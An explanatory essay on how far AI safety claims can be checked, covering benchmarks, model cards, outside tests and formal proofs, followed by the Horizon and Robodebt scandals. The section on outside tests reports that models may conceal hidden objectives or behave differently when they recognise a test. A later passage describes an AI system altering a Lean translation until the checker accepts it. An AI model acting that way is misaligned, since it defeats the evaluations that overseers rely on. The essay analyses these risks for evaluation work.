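Companies that present an AI model as safe usually choose the tests themselves, and they often leave out details an outsider would need to repeat them. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking exactly what someone claims about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the test to the claim.

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about medicines. A developer can offer several kinds of evidence that its model is safe. One is a system card (or model card), the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. With each kind, the pharmacy could easily come to believe more than anyone checked:

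| Evidence | What someone checked | Conditions | What the pharmacy may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Answers to a fixed set of questions | One version of the model in one set-up | Customers will get safe answers |
| System card | Whatever the developer chose to test and report | Mostly the developer's own tests | The developer has looked for every serious risk |
| Outside test | The dangers the testers looked for | Limited time and access | An independent body found the model safe |
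| Mathematical proof | One exactly stated property | The assumptions of the proof | The model can't go wrong |

### Safety scores that track ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks presented as safety tests measure anything beyond a model's general ability. If they don't, a developer can get a higher safety score by training a larger model and announce it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

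They started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then found the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most:

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's standardised score on one benchmark, and each w is the weight of that benchmark. The resulting capabilities score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. The researchers ranked the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 100%, unrelated ones about 0% and reversed ones −100%. The researchers counted correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%.

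The results varied widely. In this table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What a high score should indicate | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
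| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its rules | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A high TruthfulQA score is therefore mostly evidence that the model is capable, which the pharmacy could have learnt from a mathematics test. This is still worth knowing, since a more capable model will probably make fewer mistakes about medicines. But a buyer who treats the two scores as independent evidence counts much of the same evidence twice. The negative correlations also mean that the larger model with the better TruthfulQA score will tend to flatter users more and contain more information about weapons.

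Whether a model appears well calibrated can depend on the formula used. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at other confidence levels. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which in its simplest form averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but always reports 100% confidence is overconfident, yet its Brier score is 0.05, because the formula also rewards accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. A pharmacy that wanted a chatbot to admit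 doubt could therefore choose an overconfident one if it relied on Brier scores.

Developers can also cite the wrong half of a good benchmark as evidence of safety. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions that don't contain enough information for an answer, so a model that answers anyway may reveal a stereotype. For comparison, it also has questions that do contain the answer. Scores on the answerable questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on the answerable questions as a measure of safety.

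The individual correlations are imprecise. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 62% among 26 models is compatible with a true value from about 29% to 82%. The estimate is even less certain because many of the models belong to the same few families. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a benchmark's correlation can change as models improve. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero.

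Later writers have broadened the meaning of "safetywashing". *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) uses it for creating an appearance of safety by publishing information or meeting formal metrics that do little to make a system safer, a meaning close to that of audit washing. *Safety Washing*, which introduced a Safety Washing Index in 2026, uses the term to mean that current tests systematically overestimate how safe language models are.

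The index is a rubric with several criteria for auditors. It builds on a list of five mechanisms that can make a model's apparent safety on benchmarks differ from its behaviour in use. The paper distinguishes this problem from the ordinary case in which a model does worse because users' requests differ from the test questions. It cites published results for each mechanism, which can show that the mechanisms occur, but not how often they occur or how much a typical score overstates safety. An auditor who wants to know the gap between scores and real behaviour has to measure both, whereas Ren's correlation can be calculated from a table of scores alone.

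### The same model with two scores

Even when a benchmark measures the right thing, its score applies only to the set-up tested. Two well-known benchmarks measure capability rather than safety, but they illustrate this and other weaknesses of scores in general.

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Each score came from a different harness, the software that gives a model each puzzle, keeps track of what has happened and carries out the model's moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the information a model works with during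 a long task.

Both figures are correct, but OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), claimed that the model "saturates" the benchmark, which fits only the higher figure. A customer who builds a product without OpenAI's features has more reason to expect performance like the lower figure. The same thing can happen with safety tests. A developer might test a chatbot together with a filter that blocks dangerous requests, then sell the pharmacy access to the model without the filter.

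Some of the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, were faulty. The benchmark consists of 500 real programming problems that human reviewers had screened. A model writes a solution to each problem, and the tests accept or reject it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked the problems where such faults were most likely, so the rate for the rest may be much lower, but these 82 make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

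The audit also found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models. Faulty tests lower scores and familiar problems raise them, so a reader can't tell whether a published score is too high or too low. OpenAI competes on this benchmark and so has an interest in its reputation, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also rated it "Flawed" in September 2026. Safety benchmarks with fewer users may have similar faults that nobody has looked for.

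### How much outsiders can check

Readers could allow for such problems if developers described their tests fully. Two audits in 2026 examined how often they do. In one, *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and used a six-field rubric to judge whether a reader could check each claim with only the information released alongside it. Only 21% of the claims passed. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the material needed to repeat the test.

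No result could contradict the claim that a chatbot "shows strong resistance to misuse". The claim that it refused 490 of 500 harmful requests is much better, but to check it, a reader still needs the requests, the instructions the model received and the rule for deciding what counts as a refusal.

Chaudhury describes the audit as a proof of concept, and it covers only 61 claims. Even if they were a random sample of all such claims, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%.

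The larger audit is Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*. It covers 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). They come from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that evaluates language models. Mahule rated each claim on a three-point scale based on principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries:

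| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims had the weakest support, although buyers most need to rely on them. Mahule gives a 95% interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims, which is almost exactly what 412 unrelated claims would give. But claims from the same document probably resemble each other, since a careful developer tends to be careful throughout, so the true uncertainty is larger. The interval also doesn't account for disagreement about how to rate a claim.

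Averaging the two results would be a mistake. Chaudhury judged whether a reader could check a claim, whereas Mahule judged how well the evidence supported it, and a developer can give good evidence for a claim that outsiders cannot check. HELM's reports also come from university researchers instead of the models' developers. Neither result is an estimate of how many claims are false. The developer of an unsafe model can publish a vague claim as easily as the developer of a safe one, so the claim's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

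*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines claims that developers can shrink a model without losing much performance. None of the 16 eligible sources had released a file of the model's answers to each question in the relevant tests. Without these answers, a reader can't tell whether a compressed model with the same average score makes new mistakes. A model and its compressed version could each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and still differ on as many as 40 of them. The claims were about capability, but the difference could affect safety if, for example, a pharmacy used the compressed model and its 20 new mistakes were about overdoses.

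Developers have good reasons to keep test material private. Publishing dangerous requests could help people misuse a model, and future models might train on published questions, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. But developers also have a reason to publish only what makes them look good. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, published on an individual's website, examines eight documents and frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It points out that the evidence that matters most for a decision can remain inside the company.

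Longer documents would not necessarily help. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds three common gaps in rules that require developers to disclose their training data. The required information may not serve the rule's purpose, the rule may not be enforced, and publishing the information may not change what developers do or what the public understands. A developer could answer every question on a form and still leave the pharmacy unable to tell whether the chatbot gives safe advice about children's doses.

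### Outside tests and claims of absence

Some developers let outside organisations test their models before release. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisations METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI among these testers. The arrangements are voluntary, and testers mostly see what a model does rather than how it works inside.

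Tests of this kind can establish that a model is able to do something, such as write working malicious software. A test that finds nothing dangerous is harder to interpret. If 1,000 test conversations contain no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper 95% limit). At that rate, a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day would give about 3,000 dangerous answers daily, assuming its users behave like the testers.

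Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests therefore can't establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test produces the same results as a model without one. A clean result would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, much like the visual inspection of the Brumadinho dam, but only if the concealment were perfect. If a concealing model would be caught in 30% of test programmes, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which is still weak evidence that the model has no hidden objective.

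Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. They stress that a fragile claim may still be true. They also think behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a model treats demographic groups differently.

Seth and Sankarapu want testers to look inside the model for hidden objectives. They cite an experiment with probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and raised false alarms on 1% of honest ones. At those rates, an honest answer is about 20 to 100 times as likely as a deceptive one to raise no alarm. But the researchers used examples they already knew to be deceptive or honest, and a new model's deception might look different.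 Outside testers also rarely get the access that probes require. Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

### What a robustness proof covers

Researchers also use formal verification, the kind of proof in the FinBot experiment, on software that classifies images. For a given image x, a typical robustness guarantee is

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

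f(x) is the label the software gives the image, xᵢ is one colour value of one pixel, and ε is the largest change allowed in any value. If colour values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the guarantee covers every image in which no value differs from the original by more than 8.

Ren and colleagues used the same limit for attacks, in which software searches for a small change that fools the classifier. When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, but a proof rules out every attack within the limit. Testing could not do this, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each with up to 17 possible settings within the limit, and no computer could try all the combinations.

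Suppose a car manufacturer has this guarantee for a photograph of a stop sign. A strip of white tape on the sign affects few pixels but changes them by far more than 8 steps, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The toaster patch that Koskinen describes falls outside such a guarantee for the same reason. The guarantee also doesn't apply at dusk, when the whole image might be 30 steps darker, or if the camera moves slightly and a white pixel at the edge of a letter becomes red. Any other photograph of the same sign needs its own proof.

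The formula also doesn't include the correct label. If the software misclassifies the stop sign as a speed limit sign, the guarantee means it will still do so after any small change. A driver who reads that the system is "provably robust" would probably expect it to recognise the sign, even with tape on it or at dusk.

In text, the numerical size of a change is an even worse guide to how much the meaning changes. Changing one word, from "two tablets" to "ten tablets", can make safe advice deadly, while a complete rewording may leave the advice the same. A developer who wants to prove that a pharmacy chatbot is safe must first define mathematically which answers are dangerous.

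Broader claims also require a mathematical model of the world. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes a proposal with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification. The speaker objects that reality is complicated and partly unknown. A proof that a chatbot's advice harms nobody might assume, for instance, that customers report all the medicines they take.

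In the same talk, the speaker warns that computers round most numbers, so a proof that treats them as exact may not hold for the program that actually runs. An analyst can often work out how large the rounding errors could become and allow for them in the proof, which is much harder to do with an unknown fact about customers. The speaker therefore goes too far in calling the conclusions of any proof that treats numbers as exact completely irrelevant.

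People can also prove the wrong statement. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which discusses AI-produced research, distinguishes the claim in a paper from the "artefact" that a tool checks, such as a formal version of a theorem. If the two don't match, a reliable verdict on the artefact can leave the claim unsupported. An AI system may, for example, translate an argument for Lean, a program that checks proofs. If success means only that Lean accepts the translation, the system keeps revising it until it passes, and the final version may prove something other than what the researcher wrote. A lift owner who tries one certifier after another also stops at the first pass, but the AI system changes the thing being checked, while the owner doesn't change the lift.

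### Proofs about secret models

Developers could also use cryptography to prove something about a model without revealing it. With a cryptographic commitment, a company publishes a kind of fingerprint of its model and can't later substitute another model without detection. With a zero-knowledge proof, it can show that a statement about secret data is true without disclosing the data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) combines the two techniques to cover the whole of an AI system's development. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests that zero-knowledge proofs can offer stronger guarantees than third-party audits.

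A customer who pays for a large model over the internet can't normally tell whether the company has substituted a cheaper one. Full cryptographic proofs of each answer can take hundreds of seconds for models with billions of parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir, 2026). Jois and colleagues instead check a sample of the model's internal calculations, which reduces the time from minutes to milliseconds but gives the customer a statistical argument rather than a full proof. The method withstood the attacks they tried on an image classifier and on the language model Llama-2-7B. However, it only checks which model produced the answer, so the customer could still get bad advice from the correct model.

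Researchers who build technical tools for AI governance have to turn a governance problem into a precise statement about data and models, which requires assumptions about how companies and regulators behave. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that the field shares these assumptions without examining them, and that existing approaches contain systematic fallacies as a result. These fallacies let a dishonest developer pass the technical check without having the property people care about, and people then trust the developer because of the check.

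In a hypothetical case, a regulator wants to know whether a lender discriminates against women. The lender turns the question into a formula requiring that its model's approval rates for men and women differ by no more than two percentage points on a certain set of applications. It commits to the model and the applications, keeps both secret, and publishes a valid proof that the condition holds. But the lender chose the applications, and it left out the branches where the rates differ most. Its loan officers may also overrule the model, or the lender may send some applicants to a different model that the proof doesn't cover. An auditor who visited the office might ask where the applications came from, but the software only checks the proof, which is still valid.

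*Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) argues for zero-knowledge audits partly by citing diesel car software that detected laboratory tests and altered the vehicle's performance. But a cryptographic proof that such an engine met the emissions limit in the laboratory would have been valid, because the engine did meet it there. A proof about the software's complete behaviour on the road might have exposed the deception, but someone would have had to request it.

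Ordinary audits have similar loopholes, so a cryptographic proof makes things worse only if people trust it more or check less because of it. The public may not trust it more, since formal verification did not increase trust in FinBot, and Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, considers current methods inadequate for winning genuine public trust. Regulators who accept a proof in place of an inspection seem more likely to trust it too much. Paris and colleagues would keep verification, but want technical checks used alongside non-technical ones and researchers from more disciplines to help design both.

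### The case for narrow claims

Proofs and tests remain useful when their owners state exactly what they cover. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, attach a proof to each action showing that it follows an agreed policy. For an agent that pays a pharmacy's bills, the policy might be

amount ≤ €500 and recipient is on the approved list

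The supplier's bank could check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its calculations, and refuse any payment without a valid proof. The proof would not show that the medicines had arrived or that the bill was genuine. Gabbay leaves open how people should write and audit such policies. But a limit on payments is worth having even if nobody can define safe behaviour in general.

A rough calculation shows how much such a check can add. Suppose the developer's evidence supports its safety claim only if the test captures the harms that matter, the company is running the model it tested, and the model has the tested property. The pharmacy gives these conditions probabilities of 70%, 80% and 90%. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 50%. A proof of the property raises this to 56%, and adding a cryptographic check on the model's identity raises it to 70%.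 More proofs and cryptographic checks can't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about whether the test captures the right harms. The pharmacy would do better to address that doubt by having a pharmacist review the test questions.

Narrow claims can also expose failure. If a company swaps its model for a cheaper one, the new model won't match the published fingerprint. When a robustness proof fails, the verifier may find an altered image that fools the classifier, and engineers can examine that image. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did worse on several benchmarks, so at least some safety scores can reflect badly on a developer's newest product.

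The pharmacy could therefore ask the developer for a specific claim: the model with this fingerprint, under these instructions and with this filter switched on, refused 490 of these 500 requests for a lethal dose on 1 October. A rival or a customer who received the same material in confidence could rerun the requests. If the model refused only 430, they could name the 60 extra requests it answered, and the developer could not reply that it had meant something else by "safe".

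## What happens to people who dispute the machine

A pharmacy that doubts a developer's safety claims can refuse to buy the chatbot, but people can only dispute a computer's output about them once a prosecutor or a benefits office acts on it. Normally, someone who says you owe them money has to prove it. When the figure comes from a computer, officials tend to treat it as proof and expect you to show that it is wrong. To do that, you need logs, error reports and source code, which belong to whoever runs the system.

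This happened on a very large scale with Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, and Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. Horizon was a conventional accounting program, and Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26. Neither used machine learning. Their results were hard to dispute because of who held the records and who had the burden of proof.

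### Shortfalls at the Post Office

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices, often alongside a village shop. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon in their branches. A company that Fujitsu owned had built the software, and Fujitsu maintained it. Horizon recorded every sale and payment and calculated how much cash and stock each branch ought to hold:

shortfall = cash and stock that Horizon expected − cash and stock that the subpostmaster counted

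A shortfall can mean that somebody stole money, gave a customer too much change or typed an extra zero, or that a software fault made Horizon overstate how much the branch should have had. The number on the screen is the same in each case. The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office generally expected them to repay any shortfall they couldn't explain.

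Subpostmasters also had to declare their accounts correct at the end of each accounting period before they could go on trading. Someone with an unexplained shortfall could put in their own money, accept a debt, or sign for cash that wasn't there and risk a charge of false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village post office in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000, which doubled when she followed the instructions. The Post Office later charged her with stealing £36,000, and she pleaded guilty to false accounting to escape the theft charge. The Post Office noted in its file that it would not accept a plea that blamed the computer, so her case looked like another in which nobody had found anything wrong with Horizon.

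In 2007, Lee Castleton disputed a shortfall of about £25,000 in a civil court without a lawyer. The judge held that Castleton had to prove the accounts wrong because he had signed them. He lost, and an order to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

The Post Office brought most of the criminal cases itself, acting as alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor. Prosecutors wrongly pursued around 1,000 people, as Lloyd reported in *Post Office scandal*. Some went to prison, some lost their homes or businesses, and some killed themselves.

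### The presumption that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone relying on computer evidence in English courts to show that the system was working properly and that nobody was misusing it, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Call for review ‘computer-is-always-right' law* explains. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, just as Horizon was arriving in branches. Courts then returned to an older common-law presumption, which treats computers as mechanical instruments. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) gives the presumption in its classic form, that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there is evidence to the contrary.

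The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had recommended the repeal. It reasoned that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from someone entering wrong data. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the basis for the presumption incorrect, and Horizon is a good counterexample because a false shortfall looks just like theft, so the error isn't obvious.

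Courts have had similar problems with their own software. In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, Thimbleby refers to an IT failure in the English court service that affected more than 600 cases, and says the service covered it up. Solicitors Journal describes a bug in the service's software that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear.

Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for overturning the presumption as low, and once a defendant reaches it the prosecution has to prove the system's reliability to the criminal standard. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available to someone without access to the system. To justify a court order for the other side's records, the defendant has to raise a doubt about the system, which is hard to do without those records. *The legal rule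 that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (2022), a briefing note, calls the presumption's consequences "unforeseen and unjust".

The presumption also leads courts to ask whether a computer generally works, rather than how likely it is that a particular shortfall came from theft. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts once a month and Horizon gets 99.9% of the balances right. It would still produce 120 false shortfalls a year. If 80 subpostmasters a year steal money and each theft shows up as one shortfall, only 40% of the 200 shortfalls come from theft. Honest typing mistakes would lower the share further. A court could therefore find that Horizon generally works and convict someone who is probably innocent.

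Still, the presumption can't explain everything. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that the civil courts lost their equivalent of section 69 in 1995 and that no presumption replaced it. Castleton still had to prove the accounts wrong, because he had signed them. At Seema Misra's trial for theft in 2010, the prosecution called a Fujitsu engineer to vouch for Horizon instead of relying on the presumption. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

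### What the records showed

A group of 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, eventually took the Post Office to the High Court. Together they could pay for lawyers and an expert, and they obtained Fujitsu's internal log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust". He found the version that replaced it in 2010 better but still of questionable robustness, and he had a fairly good opinion only of the version in use from 2017.

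He found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. Fujitsu's staff could also change those accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. He compared the Post Office's defence of Horizon to maintaining that the earth is flat.

Counsel goes too far in writing that the judgment revealed the presumption as false, because a presumption that allows for exceptions can survive one. But the judgment did show that establishing an exception took hundreds of claimants, years of litigation and their opponent's confidential records. The Post Office had spent more than £100 million trying to stop the claimants from proving that Horizon was to blame, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. It settled for £57.75 million, most of which went to the claimants' legal costs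 and the investors who had funded the case.

The judgment opened the way for criminal appeals. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including those of Hamilton and Misra. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly or disclose what it knew, and that these failures made the prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court. In May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in a single Act, but the Act did not cover cases that the Department for Work and Pensions had brought. The department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for alleged benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support, and in July 2026 it still hadn't finished reviewing the cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

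Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, chaired the public inquiry. The first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, covered the scandal's human impact and compensation, leaving detailed questions of blame to later volumes. He thought it a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) gives a figure of at least seven. Williams also found that some Post Office employees, senior and junior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

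By 30 September 2026, about £1,731 million had gone to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Hyde describes the claims process as slow and adversarial. Some claimants had been told they lacked sufficient evidence for a fixed payment, years after a court had found the records unreliable. In October the government announced an independent review for these claimants.

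The Post Office was also still defending Capture, an older program that some branches used between 1992 and 2000. The consultancy Kroll reported in 2024 that Capture was probably faulty too. In March 2026 Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, includes his speech in *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

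### The presumption in October 2026

English criminal courts still presume that computers work. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing this in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), but the government has not changed the law. Baroness Kidron recounted in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* that ministers of both main parties had given much the same reason for not changing it. They feared that a change would delay the courts, because almost every criminal case now involves computer evidence.

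In February 2026 members of the Lords proposed restoring section 69. In March they proposed a milder amendment to the same bill. It would have abolished the presumption but allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Prosecutors would not have had to prove that every phone and till worked. That largely meets the worry about delay, although some defendants would presumably raise weak challenges to gain time.

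Citing a letter from the minister, Lord Arbuthnot told the House that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German systems must meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He pointed out that criminal justice in those countries had not stopped working. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Chakrabarti nevertheless withdrew the amendment because the minister had offered to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases.

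The *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, record concern about "potentially severe consequences" if parties had to establish in every case that a computer worked correctly. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. These were meant to promote compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One of them, section 129, already requires proof that information people fed into a machine was accurate, but it expressly preserves the presumption that the machine itself was properly set. Applied to Horizon, section 129 would require prosecutors to prove that the clerk's entries were accurate, but not that the software added them up correctly.

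Computer evidence was not on the agenda in the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026). It also does not appear in the committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October. Later rules may address it, but Lord Arbuthnot accepted in March that changing the rules would leave the presumption in place.

Probable Futures, an academic project, told the Ministry of Justice that police and courts now handle the uncertain outputs of machine-learning systems, including tools that identify suspects or draft witness statements. The Home Office plans nationwide use of AI from 2027 to sort and summarise material that police may have to disclose to the defence, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process*. The defence lawyer Rebecca Smart warned that people could treat flawed outputs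 as "neutral and unchallengeable". Someone disputing one program's evidence might then depend on another program to find the records.

### Robodebt and the division by 26

Australians who receive unemployment benefit have to report their earnings every fortnight, because the payment falls as earnings rise. The tax office holds annual figures from employers. Between 2016 and 2019 the government compared the two. If they didn't match and the person supplied no better information, the system divided the annual figure equally among the fortnights.

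Take a person who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other 13. The annual total is A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 in every fortnight. To see what this does, suppose for simplicity that the full benefit is A$550 and that it falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100:

| In each of the 13 fortnights on benefits | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
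|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850. The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Someone who earned A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, but claimed to have earned nothing in the 13 for which they drew benefits, would have the same annual total as the honest claimant and really would owe A$5,850. The averaged figure is equally likely for both people, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it can't distinguish them. It would be correct only for people with steady earnings, which people who need unemployment benefit for part of a year seldom have.

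Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could get payslips from the employer. Robodebt left that work to the recipient, who might have to find payslips several years old from a company that no longer existed. As a result, the number of reviews could rise from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

When Justice Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* mistakenly gives the amount claimed, A$1.76 billion, as the amount recovered.

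People who appealed sometimes won. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. Those first-level decisions were private, and the department did not appeal them to the level that publishes its decisions. It could therefore lose one person's case and keep using the same calculation against everyone else. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court, which declared the debt unlawful.

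A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and linked it to at least three suicides. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging did not comply with social security law. The proposal that went to Cabinet omitted this advice. The evidence led claimants to reopen their settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million if a court approved. TRT World puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

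### Where the responsibility went

Philosophers and social scientists have several accounts of how responsibility disappears when organisations use computers. Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). They fit these two cases unevenly:

| Barrier | Horizon | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| *Many hands*: so many people contribute that nobody seems to blame | Partly. Fujitsu knew most about the faults, and the Post Office prosecuted | Partly. One department was responsible for the policy and another ran the system |
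| *Bugs*: people accept faults as inevitable, so as nobody's fault | Engineers logged faults routinely, but the Post Office denied their effects to outsiders | No. The program did what officials had designed it to do |
| *The computer as scapegoat*: people blame the machine for what they did | No. The Post Office blamed people and defended the machine | No. Officials defended the calculation |
| *Ownership without liability*: software firms profit but don't pay for harm | Largely. Taxpayers have funded the compensation so far | No. The government ran the system and paid |

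Fujitsu has accepted a moral obligation to contribute, but in February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti's group in the Lords was still asking what the company had done to repay the taxpayer. Nissenbaum's idea of the computer as scapegoat became more relevant after the scandals broke, because calling Horizon an "IT scandal" or Robodebt a "faulty algorithm" blames the computer instead of the officials who defended it.

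A closer match for Horizon is the "moral crumple zone", which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, she argued, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over the technology, and this protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected. Subpostmasters operated Horizon but could not see its code or its error log, and the Post Office blamed them for its errors. In one respect they were worse off than the pilots, because many of them were blamed for losing money that was never missing.

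Elish's idea fits Robodebt less well, because benefit recipients didn't operate anything. But the scheme gave them the job of correcting its errors, and if they couldn't find old payslips, the false debt seemed to result from their own failure to respond.

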